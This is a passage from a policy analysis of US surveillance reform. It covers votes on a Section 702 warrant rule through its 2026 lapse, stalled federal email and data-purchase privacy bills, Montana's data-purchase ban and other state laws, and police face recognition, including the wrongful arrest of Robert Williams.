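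The ruling changed less than its wording suggests. The evidence against Hasbajrami stayed in the case because the agents had followed court-approved rules in good faith. The surveillance court, which supervises the program, had reached the opposite conclusion in 2024. As of March 2026 the case was before the Second Circuit again. The Congressional Research Service explains that even if the government loses there, the surveillance court would still not require warrants, although trial courts in that circuit could exclude the evidence. Exclusion would matter only for searches that lead to a prosecution. Critics of the ruling add that the government could easily find reasons to call its next search urgent. A statute could close that loophole and also cover searches that never lead to a prosecution.

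### The agencies' objections

FBI director Kash Patel testified at his confirmation hearing that requiring a warrant "in real time" was incompatible with protecting Americans. Reformers have usually responded by including an emergency exception. The FBI has also weakened the objection by searching less. Requiring a warrant for every search would have meant about 327 applications a day in 2022, but would mean about 20 at the 2025 rate. That is still a lot of work for a court that grants a few hundred individual surveillance orders a year, which is one reason to require a warrant only when an agent wants to read the results.

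Agencies also search for Americans in order to protect them. If foreign hackers are planning to attack a hospital, a search for the hospital's email addresses might show how far they have got. *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers* lists 786 searches for victims and 3,934 for the subjects of investigations, apparently for 2025. Reformers reply that a victim can consent to a search, and reform proposals have included an exception for consent. The exception would work for the hospital, but it works less well when the FBI doesn't yet know who the victim is, or when asking for consent would reveal how the FBI learned of the plot.

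The hardest objection to the warrant rule is that agents may need to search before they have enough evidence for a warrant. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence states that agencies often run US-person queries "as the first step" in detecting a threat, when they "may not have probable cause." For example, an agent who finds an unfamiliar American number in a suspect's phone may want to check whether it also appears in the foreign collection. The agent can move on if it doesn't, but if it does, the search may produce the probable cause that a judge would have required beforehand.

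No exception can fully meet this objection, because letting agents search before they have grounds for a search would largely defeat the purpose of a warrant rule. The Second Circuit gave the best reply when it wrote that it is "at odds" with the Fourth Amendment to read a large store of someone's communications without any reason to suspect that person. An agent with only an unfamiliar number can still interview people or look at public records, as in any other investigation.

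The two sides disagree about what a query is. The agencies compare it to an officer looking through office files that the government has already lawfully obtained, while the coalition considers it a new intrusion on someone the government was never allowed to target. The Second Circuit thought the agencies' comparison might hold when the FBI searches its own records, but it saw more serious questions when the FBI searches much larger databases that other agencies built for foreign intelligence. The coalition has the stronger argument when an agent wants to read the contents of messages, but a weaker case for requiring probable cause just to learn whether a number appears in the data.

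### Five votes in the House and one in the Senate

| Date | Proposal | Vote | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2014 | Massie–Lofgren amendment to the defense spending bill | 293–123 | Adopted, later dropped |
| June 2015 | Massie–Lofgren again | 255–174 | Adopted, later dropped |
| June 2016 | Massie–Lofgren again | 198–222 | Rejected |
| January 2018 | Amash–Lofgren substitute for the renewal bill | 183–233 | Rejected |
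| April 2024 | Biggs amendment to the renewal bill | 212–212 | Failed on a tie |
| April 2024, Senate | Durbin amendment to the renewal bill | 42–50 | Rejected |

Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican, and Zoe Lofgren proposed to bar the government from spending money on US-person queries without a warrant. The House first passed their proposal by a wide margin, a year after the Snowden leak. But they had attached it to a spending bill, and the negotiators who wrote the final version left it out in both 2014 and 2015. Members who wanted it back would then have had to vote against funding much of the government. Section 702 was not due to expire until the end of 2017, so its supporters had no need to bargain.

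The 2016 vote came four days after a gunman who had declared loyalty to the Islamic State killed 49 people at a nightclub in Orlando, Florida. Opponents argued that the amendment would prevent investigators from checking whether the gunman had been in touch with terrorists abroad. A warrant for that search would very likely have been easy to get. Still, the amendment received 57 fewer votes than it had the year before.

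In January 2018 the coalition finally had a chance to change the law because it was about to expire. Justin Amash and Lofgren offered a full replacement for the renewal bill that included a warrant rule. The Trump administration, Republican leaders and the Democratic leader, Nancy Pelosi, all opposed it. The amendment would have passed if 26 of the 55 Democrats who voted no had switched sides. Congress instead enacted a law that required a court order only before the FBI read search results in certain criminal investigations unrelated to national security. The FBI reported obtaining no such orders in the years that followed.

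The coalition came closest in April 2024, when the House split 212–212 on an amendment by Andy Biggs, an Arizona Republican. It would have required a warrant, with exceptions for emergencies, consent and certain cybersecurity searches. In favor were 128 Republicans and 84 Democrats; 86 Republicans and 126 Democrats were against. The amendment failed because House rules treat a tie as a defeat. Speaker Mike Johnson, a Louisiana Republican, voted no. He had criticized the FBI's abuses as a member of the Judiciary Committee, but said that classified briefings he received as speaker had given him another perspective. The Biden administration also lobbied against the amendment. In the Senate, Richard Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, proposed the milder version, which required a warrant only to read the search results, and lost by eight votes.

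The bill that survived was the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act. According to Himes's fact sheet, it contains more than 50 reforms, and 147 House Democrats, 71 percent of the caucus, voted for it. The act limited FBI searches and also changed which companies must help the government. The old definition mainly covered telephone and internet companies, while the new one also covers many other businesses with access to equipment that carries or stores communications, with exceptions for places such as hotels and restaurants. Goitein described the result as "a dizzying range of U.S. companies and organizations." Supporters said they meant to close a narrower gap, reportedly involving data centers. Senator Mark Warner promised to tighten the wording, but the fix did not become law.

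So a campaign to restrict searches ended with a law that may have widened collection. One more vote would have broken the tie, but across the decade the rule failed under presidents and congressional leaders of both parties. Those leaders controlled the final bill, and they could offer hesitant members stricter FBI procedures as a safer alternative to requiring a judge's approval.

House conservatives did win one concession in 2024. To get the bill to the floor, Johnson cut the renewal from five years to two, so the next fight over renewal would come in April 2026.

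### The spring of 2026

The coalition seemed well placed when that fight began. Jim Jordan, the Ohio Republican who chaired the House Judiciary Committee, said in Bloomberg Government's *Embattled US Spy Law Up for Renewal Revives Call for Warrants* (2025) that it was "important to get the warrant requirement." But the White House wanted an extension without changes, according to Nextgov/FCW's *FBI queries of Americans’ data under FISA 702 rose 35% in 2025* (2026).

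On the night of April 16, Johnson believed he had persuaded the conservative holdouts to accept a five-year renewal with some changes, but the House voted it down early the next morning. The House then used a procedural vote to block an 18-month extension without changes, according to KEYT's *House approves short-term extension of key surveillance law* (2026). PBS's *Senate extends controversial surveillance program used by U.S. spy agencies* reports that about 20 Republicans joined most Democrats in blocking it. Shortly after 2 a.m., the House approved a 10-day extension by voice vote, and the Senate agreed.

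Johnson tried again on April 29 with a three-year renewal. Under the bill, an attorney would have to approve FBI searches aimed at Americans, officials would have to justify each query in writing to the director of national intelligence, and anyone who intentionally misused the data could face five years in prison (Michigan Public). The bill did not require a warrant. It passed 235 to 191, with 42 Democrats in favor and 22 Republicans against (NHPR, 2026). It would have failed on a tie if 22 of those Democrats had voted no.

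To win over conservatives, Johnson had also attached a ban on a central bank digital currency, a hypothetical digital dollar that some lawmakers fear would let the government watch what people spend. This was also a privacy demand, but it came from only one side of the coalition and was unrelated to foreign intelligence. NPR's *House extends a controversial spy tool, but Senate path is unclear* (2026) reported that Senate Majority Leader John Thune, a South Dakota Republican, had repeatedly said the ban could not pass the Senate. Attaching it helped the bill pass the House but left the bill with little chance in the Senate.

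The Senate ignored the bill and passed a 45-day extension by voice vote on April 30. The House accepted it the same day, 261 to 111, according to The Washington Times (2026). In return, Ron Wyden got the leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee to agree to have the government declassify a secret surveillance-court opinion within 15 days, according to Nextgov/FCW's *House passes 45-day FISA extension after senators secure declassification deal* (2026). The leaders sent the administration a letter asking it to do so, but a request from two senators does not bind the executive branch. On June 22, the Congressional Research Service found no sign that the government had published the opinion.

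### What Bill Pulte's appointment changed

By early June, Warner and Tom Cotton, the Republican chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, had agreed on the outline of a three-year renewal with moderate changes but, once again, no warrant rule. The changes listed in the Senate Republican Leader's *Senate Democrats Must Not Let FISA Section 702 Lapse* are attorney approval for FBI searches, records of sensitive queries and twice-yearly inspector general reviews.

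President Donald Trump then chose Bill Pulte, the federal housing finance regulator, as acting director of national intelligence. Pulte had no national-security background and had accused several of Trump's opponents of mortgage fraud. Warner turned against the bill he had negotiated and asked whether anyone thought it wise to hand Pulte "the keys to the 18 intelligence agencies" (quoted in Cappelletti, 2026, *Senate blocks extending key surveillance program following backlash over Trump pick*).

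On June 5 the Senate rejected a motion to advance the renewal, 47 to 52, with seven Republicans and nearly all Democrats opposed. Six days later the House rejected an extension to July 2 by 198 to 218, according to CBS News' *House rejects last-minute extension for key FISA spy power*. Good Morning America reported that 19 Republicans voted against the extension and seven Democrats voted for it, and that three attempts to pass short extensions in the Senate by unanimous consent also failed. On the day of the House vote, Trump named a permanent nominee, the federal prosecutor Jay Clayton, but still intended Pulte to serve for a while. He had also said he would oppose an extension unless Congress paired it with a Republican elections bill, according to ASA's *FISA Section 702 Lapses as Congress and White House Clash*. On June 12 Section 702 expired for the first time since Congress created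 it.

Support for reform explains less of the Senate vote than Wyden suggested when he called it proof that "reform efforts transcend red and blue." The Denver Gazette reported that several Republicans voted no because they wanted a warrant rule, while Democrats largely withheld their votes over Pulte. Democratic leaders did say they could not support renewal "without significant reforms," but Warner had been ready to support a bill without a warrant rule a few days earlier.

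The vote counts also suggest that Democratic opposition blocked the renewal. The Senate motion needed 60 votes and would have fallen six short even if all seven Republican opponents had switched. In the House, Johnson used a fast-track procedure that requires a two-thirds majority, and the extension would have failed even if every Republican had supported it. Republican holdouts may have made the ordinary procedure, which needs only a simple majority, look too risky after the defeat in April, but they could not have stopped the renewal in the Senate by themselves.

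In April, before Pulte was an issue, the House still refused to pass either a five-year deal or a plain 18-month extension. Only 42 Democrats supported that month's three-year bill, compared with 147 for the 2024 act. The bills differed, and some of the drop came from Democrats who had grown warier of the surveillance power because Trump now held it. Even so, progressives and conservative holdouts together had kept the program on short extensions. If the 18-month version had passed, Section 702 would have run until about October 2027, and Democrats would have had no renewal to withhold when Trump chose Pulte.

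It is fairest to credit the coalition with keeping the question open until June, and anger over Pulte's appointment with turning an unfinished negotiation into a lapse. Without the appointment, Congress would probably have passed a three-year renewal with more FBI paperwork and no warrant rule, although Michigan Public's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026) cautions that a deal was far from certain. The coalition had prevented a long renewal in April but had not assembled a majority for its own warrant rule in either chamber.

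### A lapse that stops nothing until March 2027

The expiration of Section 215 in 2015 swayed so many senators because it put the phone-records program at immediate risk. Section 702 collection, however, can continue after the statute expires, because the surveillance court's yearly approval, reportedly last given in March 2026, remains in effect. Jamie Raskin, the top Democrat on the House Judiciary Committee, said in the June debate that collection could continue until at least March 17, 2027.

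Rick Crawford, the Arkansas Republican who chairs the House Intelligence Committee, disagreed about the effects, warning that the database would become "increasingly out of date" and that companies might refuse to cooperate. The Congressional Research Service supports Raskin on the law. Existing orders to companies remain binding, companies keep their protection from lawsuits, and the surveillance court can still enforce the orders. In 2008 the same court enforced an order issued under a predecessor law that had expired. According to Michigan Public, a company that refuses risks a fine of $250,000 a day, and the court has 30 days to resolve a challenge.

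Some risk remained that a company would stop cooperating while it fought an order. Glenn Gerstell, a former NSA general counsel, thought it irresponsible to accept any risk that Congress could easily remove, though he did not consider the lapse "a horrific risk." Goitein expected the court to deal with any refusal quickly.

Once the current approval runs out, the government will generally have to show a judge probable cause to believe that each target is a foreign power or its agent. Many of its roughly 350,000 targets would probably not meet that test. This makes March 2027 a much more serious deadline than June 2026 was, and helps explain why members hesitate to use it as they used the Section 215 deadline. Obama's review group found that the Section 215 phone records were not essential to preventing attacks, but even the oversight board members who wanted judges to approve searches considered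 Section 702 valuable. A threat to let Section 702 end is therefore less believable and riskier for the member who makes it.

### The lame-duck session

Democrats won control of both chambers in the November 2026 midterm elections, starting in January. Supporters of the program in both parties saw this as a reason to hurry. Baratta reported that Himes, who is in line to chair the House Intelligence Committee, said Congress should renew the program before the new members arrive because "it's going to be a very different 702" that passes in early 2027. Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, described the plan to attach the renewal to the annual defense bill.

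The attorney general, the director of national intelligence and the head of the CIA asked Congress in November to restore the lapsed powers, according to Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Trump officials urge renewal of warrantless spying law*. They warned that delay would endanger Americans at home and troops abroad. Collection was continuing under the March approval, so the warning applied more to the coming spring than to the remaining weeks of 2026.

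Wyden told Sledge that he had never felt so close to real reform. On December 4, *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* still described Congress as weighing both a renewal through the defense bill and a warrant rule. If the defense bill renews the program for several years, the coalition will lose the March deadline before the new majority can use it. If Congress waits, reformers will have more allies and keep the deadline, but a bill would still need 60 votes in the Senate and the signature of a president whose FBI director has testified against a warrant.

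## What happens to popular privacy bills that have no deadline?

Most of the laws the coalition wants to change never expire, so reformers have to persuade both chambers of Congress to act without a deadline. The House passed two privacy bills, one by 419 to 0 and the other by 219 to 199, but neither became law. Montana, however, enacted a version of the second bill within three months of its introduction.

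### The Email Privacy Act

Under the Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986, investigators needed a warrant to make a provider hand over an email it had stored for 180 days or less. For older email they needed only a subpoena, which involves less oversight by a judge. In 1986, few people left messages on a provider's computers for long. Representative Kevin Yoder, a Kansas Republican who later sponsored a bill to end the rule, said Congress had assumed such email "was abandoned, like trash on a street corner" (quoted in The Intercept, *Email Privacy Bill Passes House Unanimously*, 2016). By 2010 many people kept years of correspondence online, and the warrant requirement stopped covering those messages after 180 days, even though it still covered printed copies in a desk drawer.

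That year, companies and advocacy groups formed the Digital Due Process coalition to update the law. Its members included Google, Microsoft, AT&T, the ACLU, EFF and two groups on the free-market right, Americans for Tax Reform and the Competitive Enterprise Institute. The companies had a commercial reason to join, because customers might hesitate to store files online if the police could read them more easily there than at home.

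The Email Privacy Act would have required a warrant for stored messages of any age. By April 2016 it had 315 sponsors in the 435-member House, more than any other bill still waiting for a vote, according to Fortune's *Stalled Email Privacy Bill Advances in Congress* (2016). The Judiciary Committee approved it 28 to 0 after the bill's sponsors dropped a requirement that the government notify people whose email it obtained. The full House passed it 419 to 0 two weeks later. The ACLU, several technology trade groups and the free-market Institute for Policy Innovation all praised the vote, according to the institute's *House Approves Email Privacy Act 419-0*.

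Fortune reported that more than a quarter of the Senate had endorsed similar legislation, including John Cornyn of Texas, the second-ranking Republican. But Cornyn proposed an amendment in the Senate Judiciary Committee to let the FBI obtain internet browsing histories with national security letters, which need no judge's approval. The FBI had long asked for this power and considered its omission from the law a drafting mistake. Jeff Sessions, an Alabama Republican, proposed requiring companies to hand over messages whenever investigators declared an emergency. Existing law allowed companies to do this but did not require it.

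The Senate sponsors, Mike Lee and Patrick Leahy, pulled the bill from the committee's agenda on June 9 while they tried to settle the dispute with Cornyn, according to The Washington Times (2016). They never reached an agreement. With Cornyn's amendment, a bill meant to protect old email would have exposed browsing histories, and many of its supporters would have turned against it. They had reason to worry that the idea might pass. Later that month, a similar proposal fell two votes short of the 60 it needed on the Senate floor.

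Civil agencies objected for a different reason. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which investigates financial fraud but does not bring criminal charges, cannot apply for a criminal warrant. It argued that the bill would leave it no way to get email from a provider when a suspect had deleted messages or refused to produce them. Reformers replied that the SEC could subpoena the suspect and ask a court to enforce the subpoena, but that works poorly against someone who has destroyed the evidence. However, the exception the SEC wanted would have given every civil regulator a way around the warrant rule.

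The House passed the bill again in February 2017, this time by voice vote. According to Next TV's *House Passes Email Privacy Act*, the Senate committee had held over the first version after members offered amendments that could have undone a compromise. The Senate did not vote on the second version either. In 2018 the House added the measure to the annual defense bill, but the final defense bill left it out.

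No senator had to vote against the Email Privacy Act. The unanimous House vote may also have overstated support for the bill, because members who shared the agencies' doubts could vote for a popular measure and leave the objections to the Senate.

### What the courts and companies did instead

By the time the House voted, the bill's main aim had largely been achieved without Congress. *United States v. Warshak* (2010) involved Steven Warshak, a seller of herbal supplements convicted of fraud. Investigators had obtained about 27,000 of his emails from his provider with a subpoena and a court order, as the 1986 law allowed. The federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit ruled that people reasonably expect their email to stay private, as they do their letters and phone calls. It held that the government needs a warrant to make a provider hand over the contents, and that the 1986 law is unconstitutional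 to the extent that it says otherwise. Warshak gained little, because the court let prosecutors keep evidence that investigators had gathered in good faith under that law.

The ruling bound courts only in Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee. But Google, Microsoft, Yahoo and Facebook began to demand a warrant for message contents nationwide. The Justice Department made warrants its general practice in criminal cases, and the SEC told Congress that it had stopped sending providers subpoenas for email contents.

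This probably weakened the campaign for the bill, since the companies had already won the rule they wanted for most criminal investigations. The remaining gap mattered less to the public, but it was real because company policy and Justice Department practice can change. The Supreme Court has not ruled directly on the contents of stored email, although its decisions on phone-location data make the 1986 rule hard to defend.

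### The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act

No court ruling of this kind has stopped the government from buying data. The 1986 law generally bars phone and email companies from giving the government customer records without legal process, but it does not cover a broker that gets the same kind of information from a weather app. Senators Ron Wyden and Rand Paul introduced the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act in 2021 to close this gap. Representatives Zoe Lofgren and Warren Davidson led support for it in the House.

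In *Vectors for Federal Access to Personal Data*, a briefing for the Center for Democracy and Technology, Bowman and Dwyer (2026) describe the bill's four main parts. It would extend the 1986 law's restrictions to data brokers. It would ban police and intelligence agencies from buying the records it covers, or data collected illegitimately, for example by deceiving users. Courts could not admit evidence obtained in violation of the ban, and agencies could not share improperly bought data with one another. Without the last rule, one agency could buy data and share it with all the others.

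The bill got a House vote in April 2024 because another law, Section 702, was about to expire. Republicans had briefly blocked its renewal, and in the negotiations that followed, party leaders agreed to a separate vote on data purchases, according to The Hill's *House passes bill requiring warrant to purchase data from third parties*. The House passed the bill on April 17, five days after the warrant rule for Section 702 failed on a tie vote.

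Before the final vote, members rejected, 176 to 246, an amendment by Nick LaLota, a New York Republican. The House Democratic Whip's *H.R. 4639* (2024) describes it as preserving agencies' ability to obtain anything they could get without a warrant. Because the government maintains that it needs no warrant to buy data, the amendment could have undone the ban. The House agreed to clarify exceptions for public records, background checks and license plate readers, so the bill did not cover everything agencies buy.

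Police organizations said the House had taken away lawful tools for solving crimes and helping victims. Their *Law Enforcement Statement on House Passage* (2024), issued through the National Association of Police Organizations, described the data as readily available to the public. The Biden White House supported renewing Section 702 but also opposed the bill, according to IAPP's *US House passes bill limiting sale of personal data to intelligence agencies* (2024). The administration argued that companies and foreign governments could still buy data that American investigators could not.

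The White House had a point about foreign buyers, but that is a reason to restrict what brokers sell to everyone. The claim that the purchases were lawful is weaker now than in 2024 because of the Supreme Court's *Chatrie* ruling on location data. The most difficult objection is the practical one that police sometimes buy location data because they have no suspect and want to know whose phone was near a crime. They may not have enough evidence for a warrant until they have looked. Reformers see searching without a suspect as the main danger, because such a search also covers everyone else who was nearby.

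The Senate renewed Section 702 that weekend without the ban on data purchases. Paul offered the bill as an amendment to the renewal, and senators rejected it by about two to one. The standalone House bill never came to a Senate vote and died when that Congress ended. The House had also attached such a ban to its defense bill the year before, but negotiators dropped it from the final version. Reformers have since included a ban in the Government Surveillance Reform Act.

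The purchases have continued. In March 2026, FBI director Kash Patel told lawmakers that the Justice Department buys commercial data and uses it in law-enforcement operations. Bowman and Dwyer estimate that federal agencies spend at least hundreds of millions of dollars a year on brokers' data. This figure is an advocacy group's guess, extrapolated from 30 contracts worth about $86 million that the group had found by 2021, and nobody outside the government appears to know the total.

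### Montana's purchase ban

After the House vote, advocates also turned to the states. The ACLU published a model bill, the *State-Level Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act* (2024), the following month. In February 2025 Daniel Emrich, a Republican state senator in Montana, introduced Senate Bill 282 with six other Republicans and one Democrat. According to Parakul's *A New Data Privacy Law In Montana Aims to Protect Everyone*, Emrich knew a man whom federal agents had arrested over the January 6 attack on the Capitol, and was shocked to learn how investigators had used location data and other commercial records to identify participants. The ACLU of Montana supported the bill, although its lobbyist, Henry Seaton, said of Emrich, "We disagree on almost everything."

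The original text of Montana Legislature's *Montana Senate Bill SB282* (2025) said that a government body "may not obtain" a long list of data without a warrant or an investigative subpoena, which a court issues to help prosecutors gather evidence. Legislators narrowed the bill by changing "obtain" to "purchase," removing subscriber records and the catch-all category of personal data from the list, and adding an exception for undercover officers who communicate with suspects online.

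As enacted, Montana's *SB 282* (2025) forbids state and local agencies from buying, without a warrant or subpoena, people's electronic communications, precise location, records of electronic money transfers and several other kinds of sensitive data, including information about health, religion and citizenship status. Courts cannot admit evidence obtained in violation of the law, and police cannot use it to apply for a warrant.

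The early opposition came from Democrats, including all three on the Senate Judiciary Committee, who voted against the bill. In March the full Senate passed it 42 to 8, with every Republican and ten of the 18 Democrats in favor. A House committee then amended it, the House approved it 97 to 0, and the Senate accepted the changes 50 to 0 (Olness and Dietrich, 2025, *2025 Capitol Tracker*). Governor Greg Gianforte, a Republican, signed it on May 5, and it took effect in October.

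Several things made the bill easier to pass. Seaton credits "a strong libertarian streak" in Montana politics. The state constitution explicitly protects privacy, and legislators had already restricted face recognition and police searches of consumer DNA databases. The narrower text removed some likely objections. The FBI and the intelligence agencies also had little reason to fight the law, because it binds only state and local agencies. Montana's police gave up little if they were rarely buying data before the law passed.

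Because of this limit, the law would not stop the federal purchases that had angered Emrich. Emrich tried to stop them with a second bill, which would have banned selling electronic data to the federal government. PRIA's *Montana SB 453* (2025), a legislative tracker, shows that a committee set the bill aside five days after its introduction.

Brian Hofer of Secure Justice, a group that campaigns against abuses of state power, told Parakul that the law also does not stop one agency from sharing data with another. People cannot sue when an agency violates the law. A defendant can ask a judge to exclude illegally bought data, but someone the police track but never charge may not find out. EFF has pointed out that the subpoena gives police an easier alternative to a warrant.

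### Have other states followed?

No other state appears to have enacted a purchase ban like Montana's. In Colorado, a Republican and two Democrats sponsored one in 2026 that would also have let people sue. Prosecutors warned that it could hamper criminal investigations (Ventrelli, *Bill Targeting Government Purchase of Personal Data Faces Law Enforcement Opposition*, 2026). A House committee killed it 6 to 5 (Colorado General Assembly, *Ban Government Purchase of Personal Data from Third Party*, 2026).

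A Tennessee bill would have made it a crime for officials to buy data instead of getting a legally required warrant. It died in April 2026, according to BillTrack50's *TN HB2212* (2026). A Rhode Island committee held a similar bill for further study that month, according to ACLU of Rhode Island's *The Fourth Amendment is Not For Sale Act (H 8119)* (2026). Wisconsin legislators also introduced one.

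States have had more success with restrictions on sellers. *Privacy on the Map (Part 2)* (Alajaji, 2026) reports that Connecticut, Maryland, New Jersey, Oregon and Virginia have enacted new limits on how companies handle location data. New Jersey now forbids the sale of sensitive personal data. Unlike Montana's law, these laws can keep federal agencies from buying data, because they restrict what brokers may sell.

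The Maryland General Assembly's *Data Privacy Act* (2026) bars companies from knowingly selling personal data to any government body that has taken part in or supported civil immigration enforcement within the previous six months. All three sponsors were Democrats, and the bill passed 94 to 35 in the House and 28 to 8 in the Senate (LegiScan, *MD HB711*, 2026). It became law without the governor's signature.

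Maryland's and Montana's laws protect some of the same people, but very different alliances passed them. Emrich did not have immigrants in mind, and a bill written around immigration would probably not have won every Republican vote in Montana. Maryland's Democrats had large enough majorities that they did not need Republican support. They may have more trouble with enforcement. In August 2026, privacy advocates asked the state to investigate data brokers that they said were illegally selling data to police and immigration agencies (Joffe-Block, 2026, *Privacy advocates call on Maryland to investigate data brokers*).

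### What a deadline adds

| Measure | Best vote | If legislators did nothing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| USA FREEDOM Act, 2015 | House, 338–88 | Phone-records powers expired | Enacted |
| Section 702 warrant rule, 2024 | House, 212–212 | Section 702 expired | Renewed without the rule |
| Email Privacy Act, 2016–2017 | House, 419–0 | Old email rule stayed | Died in the Senate |
| Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, 2024 | House, 219–199 | Purchases continued | Died in the Senate |
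| Montana SB 282, 2025 | House, 97–0; Senate, 50–0 | Purchases remained legal | Enacted |

The Email Privacy Act had broader support in the House than the USA FREEDOM Act, but it still failed. The most likely reason is that surveillance supporters lost nothing from delay in 2016, whereas in 2015 delay threatened a program they wanted to keep.

Cornyn's record fits this explanation. He came around to the USA FREEDOM Act in June 2015, only after the phone-records powers had expired. A year later he had endorsed the principle of the email bill, but no power was about to expire, so he could hold out for what the FBI wanted.

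Deadlines do not guarantee reform. Congress renewed Section 702 in 2018 and 2024 without a warrant rule, because most members were more afraid of losing the program than of leaving it unreformed. A deadline can also be enough to win a vote but not to pass a law. The 2024 deadline got the purchase ban onto the House floor, but the ban was in a separate bill, so the Senate could renew Section 702 without it. Montana passed a ban without a deadline, although its senators did not have to overcome a filibuster or objections from federal agencies.

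These few cases cannot show how much difference a deadline makes. The successful 2015 campaign also had help from the Snowden leak and a court ruling against the phone-records program. The email campaign had a favorable ruling too, *Warshak*, but that ruling probably made a new law seem less urgent. Congress also tends to put sunsets on powers it already distrusts, and those might be easier to restrict even without a deadline. The group without deadlines has only two federal bills, so a single different decision would change the pattern. If Cornyn had withdrawn his amendment in June 2016, the Email Privacy Act might well have become law.

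## What have cities and states done about police face recognition?

Congress has passed no general law on police face recognition, so most limits come from cities, states and, in Detroit, a lawsuit. Some of these rules had bipartisan support, while others came from cities that one party dominates. Police have found ways around several of them, and Virginia and New Orleans loosened their bans within two years. States largely cannot regulate federal immigration agents, who began scanning faces with their phones in 2025.

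### From a security video to a name

A police face search starts with a probe image, a picture of someone the police want to identify, often a frame from a security video. *Expert Witness Report by Dr. Michael C King* (King, 2023) describes the steps that follow. The software finds the face, adjusts the picture and turns the facial features into a mathematical description called a template. It compares this template with existing ones made from a database of mugshots or driver's license photos, scores each photo's similarity to the probe, and lists the photos with the highest scores. An examiner then reviews the list and may choose one person as an investigative lead.

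Each company calculates the similarity score differently, and no single number means "match" on every system. The score is also not the probability that two pictures show the same person. Some agencies set a threshold and see only the candidates who score above it. Others receive a fixed number of candidates, however weak the resemblance.

A fixed list is especially risky when the database has no photo of the culprit, because every candidate is then the wrong person. *Face Recognition*, a presentation by a scientist at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), puts the software's false-alarm rate in this situation at 100 percent (Grother, 2026). Only the examiner can then prevent a mistake, but people are poor at comparing photos of strangers, and the software makes the comparison harder by picking out the innocent people who look most like the culprit.

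Thresholds reduce false matches, but a search of a large database can still return many. If the software wrongly matches two strangers once in a million comparisons, a search of 49 million photos would produce about 49 false matches. A stricter threshold would remove many of these but would also miss more true matches.

### How accurate are the searches now?

The best-known accuracy figures for face recognition date from 2019, when NIST reported that the best algorithms, given good portraits, failed to rank the right person first in about 0.1 percent of searches among 12 million people. In July 2024, a leading algorithm from the Japanese company NEC had a miss rate of 0.15 percent, according to ID Tech's *NIST’s Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024). The 2024 test also limited false matches, so the higher figure does not mean that the technology got worse.

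In June 2026, Grother said that a search with a leading recent algorithm will succeed every time if the database contains a fairly recent photo of the person and the probe image has few quality problems. He also searched for his own 2004 portrait among photos of 12 million other people. The 2026 algorithms ranked it first, with a high score, even when the probe showed him in full profile.

Performance is much worse outside those conditions. One 2024 algorithm failed to find 15.5 percent of girls and 22.3 percent of boys whose database photos were taken in their early teens, ten years before the search. False match rates also vary between groups. In one NIST test, searches for East Asian women who were not in the database produced a false match about once in 16 tries, compared with about once in 1,300 for Eastern European men. Grother also showed that a very low-resolution picture can score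 as a strong match to the wrong person, so a bad image may do more harm than a search that finds no one.

Good results on portraits are therefore weak evidence that a search will work when it starts with a dark, tilted frame from a shop's camera. Detroit police started with such a frame in the case of Robert Williams.

### The arrest of Robert Williams

In October 2018, a man in a baseball cap stole watches from a Shinola store in Detroit. The police obtained three poor-quality stills from the security video and sent them to the Michigan State Police, who searched about 49 million images. King, whom Williams's lawyers later hired as an expert, found several warning signs in the results. The state's system ran two algorithms, and each returned 243 candidates. One algorithm ranked an expired license photo of Williams ninth, while the other did not list him. Neither returned his current license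 photo, although it was in the database. A separate FBI system found no candidates.

The state analyst nevertheless selected Williams. She rated the quality of the probe image "poor" and noted that the ears, eyebrows, hairline and jaw, among other features, were hidden or unclear. A supervisor approved her choice four minutes after receiving it.

Detroit police then put Williams's photo in a six-person lineup and showed it to a security contractor who had seen the thief only in the same video. The contractor picked Williams. This added little evidence beyond the software's match, because both were based on his resemblance to the man in the video.

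According to the ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit*, the detective omitted facts from his warrant request that would have made a magistrate doubt the identification. In January 2020, officers arrested Williams, who is Black, outside his home in front of his wife and two young daughters. They held him for 30 hours. A few days later the detective decided Williams was not the man in the video, and prosecutors dropped the charges. His was the first publicly reported wrongful arrest to result from a false face match.

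The ACLU and a University of Michigan law clinic sued, and in June 2024 Detroit agreed to pay Williams $300,000 (White, 2024, *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*) and to change its rules. The police directive attached to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024) limits searches to still images and to investigations of robbery, sexual assault, aggravated assault, homicide and first-degree home invasion. A shoplifting case like Williams's would no longer qualify. Two examiners and a supervisor must approve each lead. Their report must describe the flaws in the probe image and list any other photos of the same person in the database. In Williams's case, that list would have drawn attention to the license photo that the search missed.

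The most important change concerns lineups. Officers now need independent evidence against a person before putting that person in a lineup, and they may show the lineup only to an eyewitness. Even then, they cannot arrest someone based on the face search and the lineup alone.

Milder safeguards had a poor record. The ACLU of Maryland pointed out in a letter about police policy that in most of the known wrongful arrests, officers had been warned that a face match was not an identification and made the arrest anyway. Detroit's police department told Michigan Public (*It didn't make sense at all*, 2024) that it began requiring three sign-offs after the Williams case. But in 2023, its officers arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking she had not committed, again after a false face match and a photo lineup. The ACLU's *Civil Rights Advocates Achieve the Nation's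 Strongest Police Department Policy* counts three such arrests in Detroit, all of Black people.

Detroit's promise not to weaken the rules and the court's power to enforce the agreement both last only four years. After June 2028, the police department can ask its civilian board to loosen the rules. Because the deadline applies to the restrictions rather than the surveillance power, it will put pressure on the people who want to keep the restrictions.

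### Why the Cummings–Jordan hearings produced no law

In May 2019, months before Williams's arrest, the House Oversight Committee held the first of three hearings on face recognition. Elijah Cummings, a Maryland Democrat, chaired the committee, and Jim Jordan of Ohio was its senior Republican. Members at the hearing ranged from Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Rashida Tlaib on the left to Justin Amash and Thomas Massie on the libertarian right, according to the committee's transcript.

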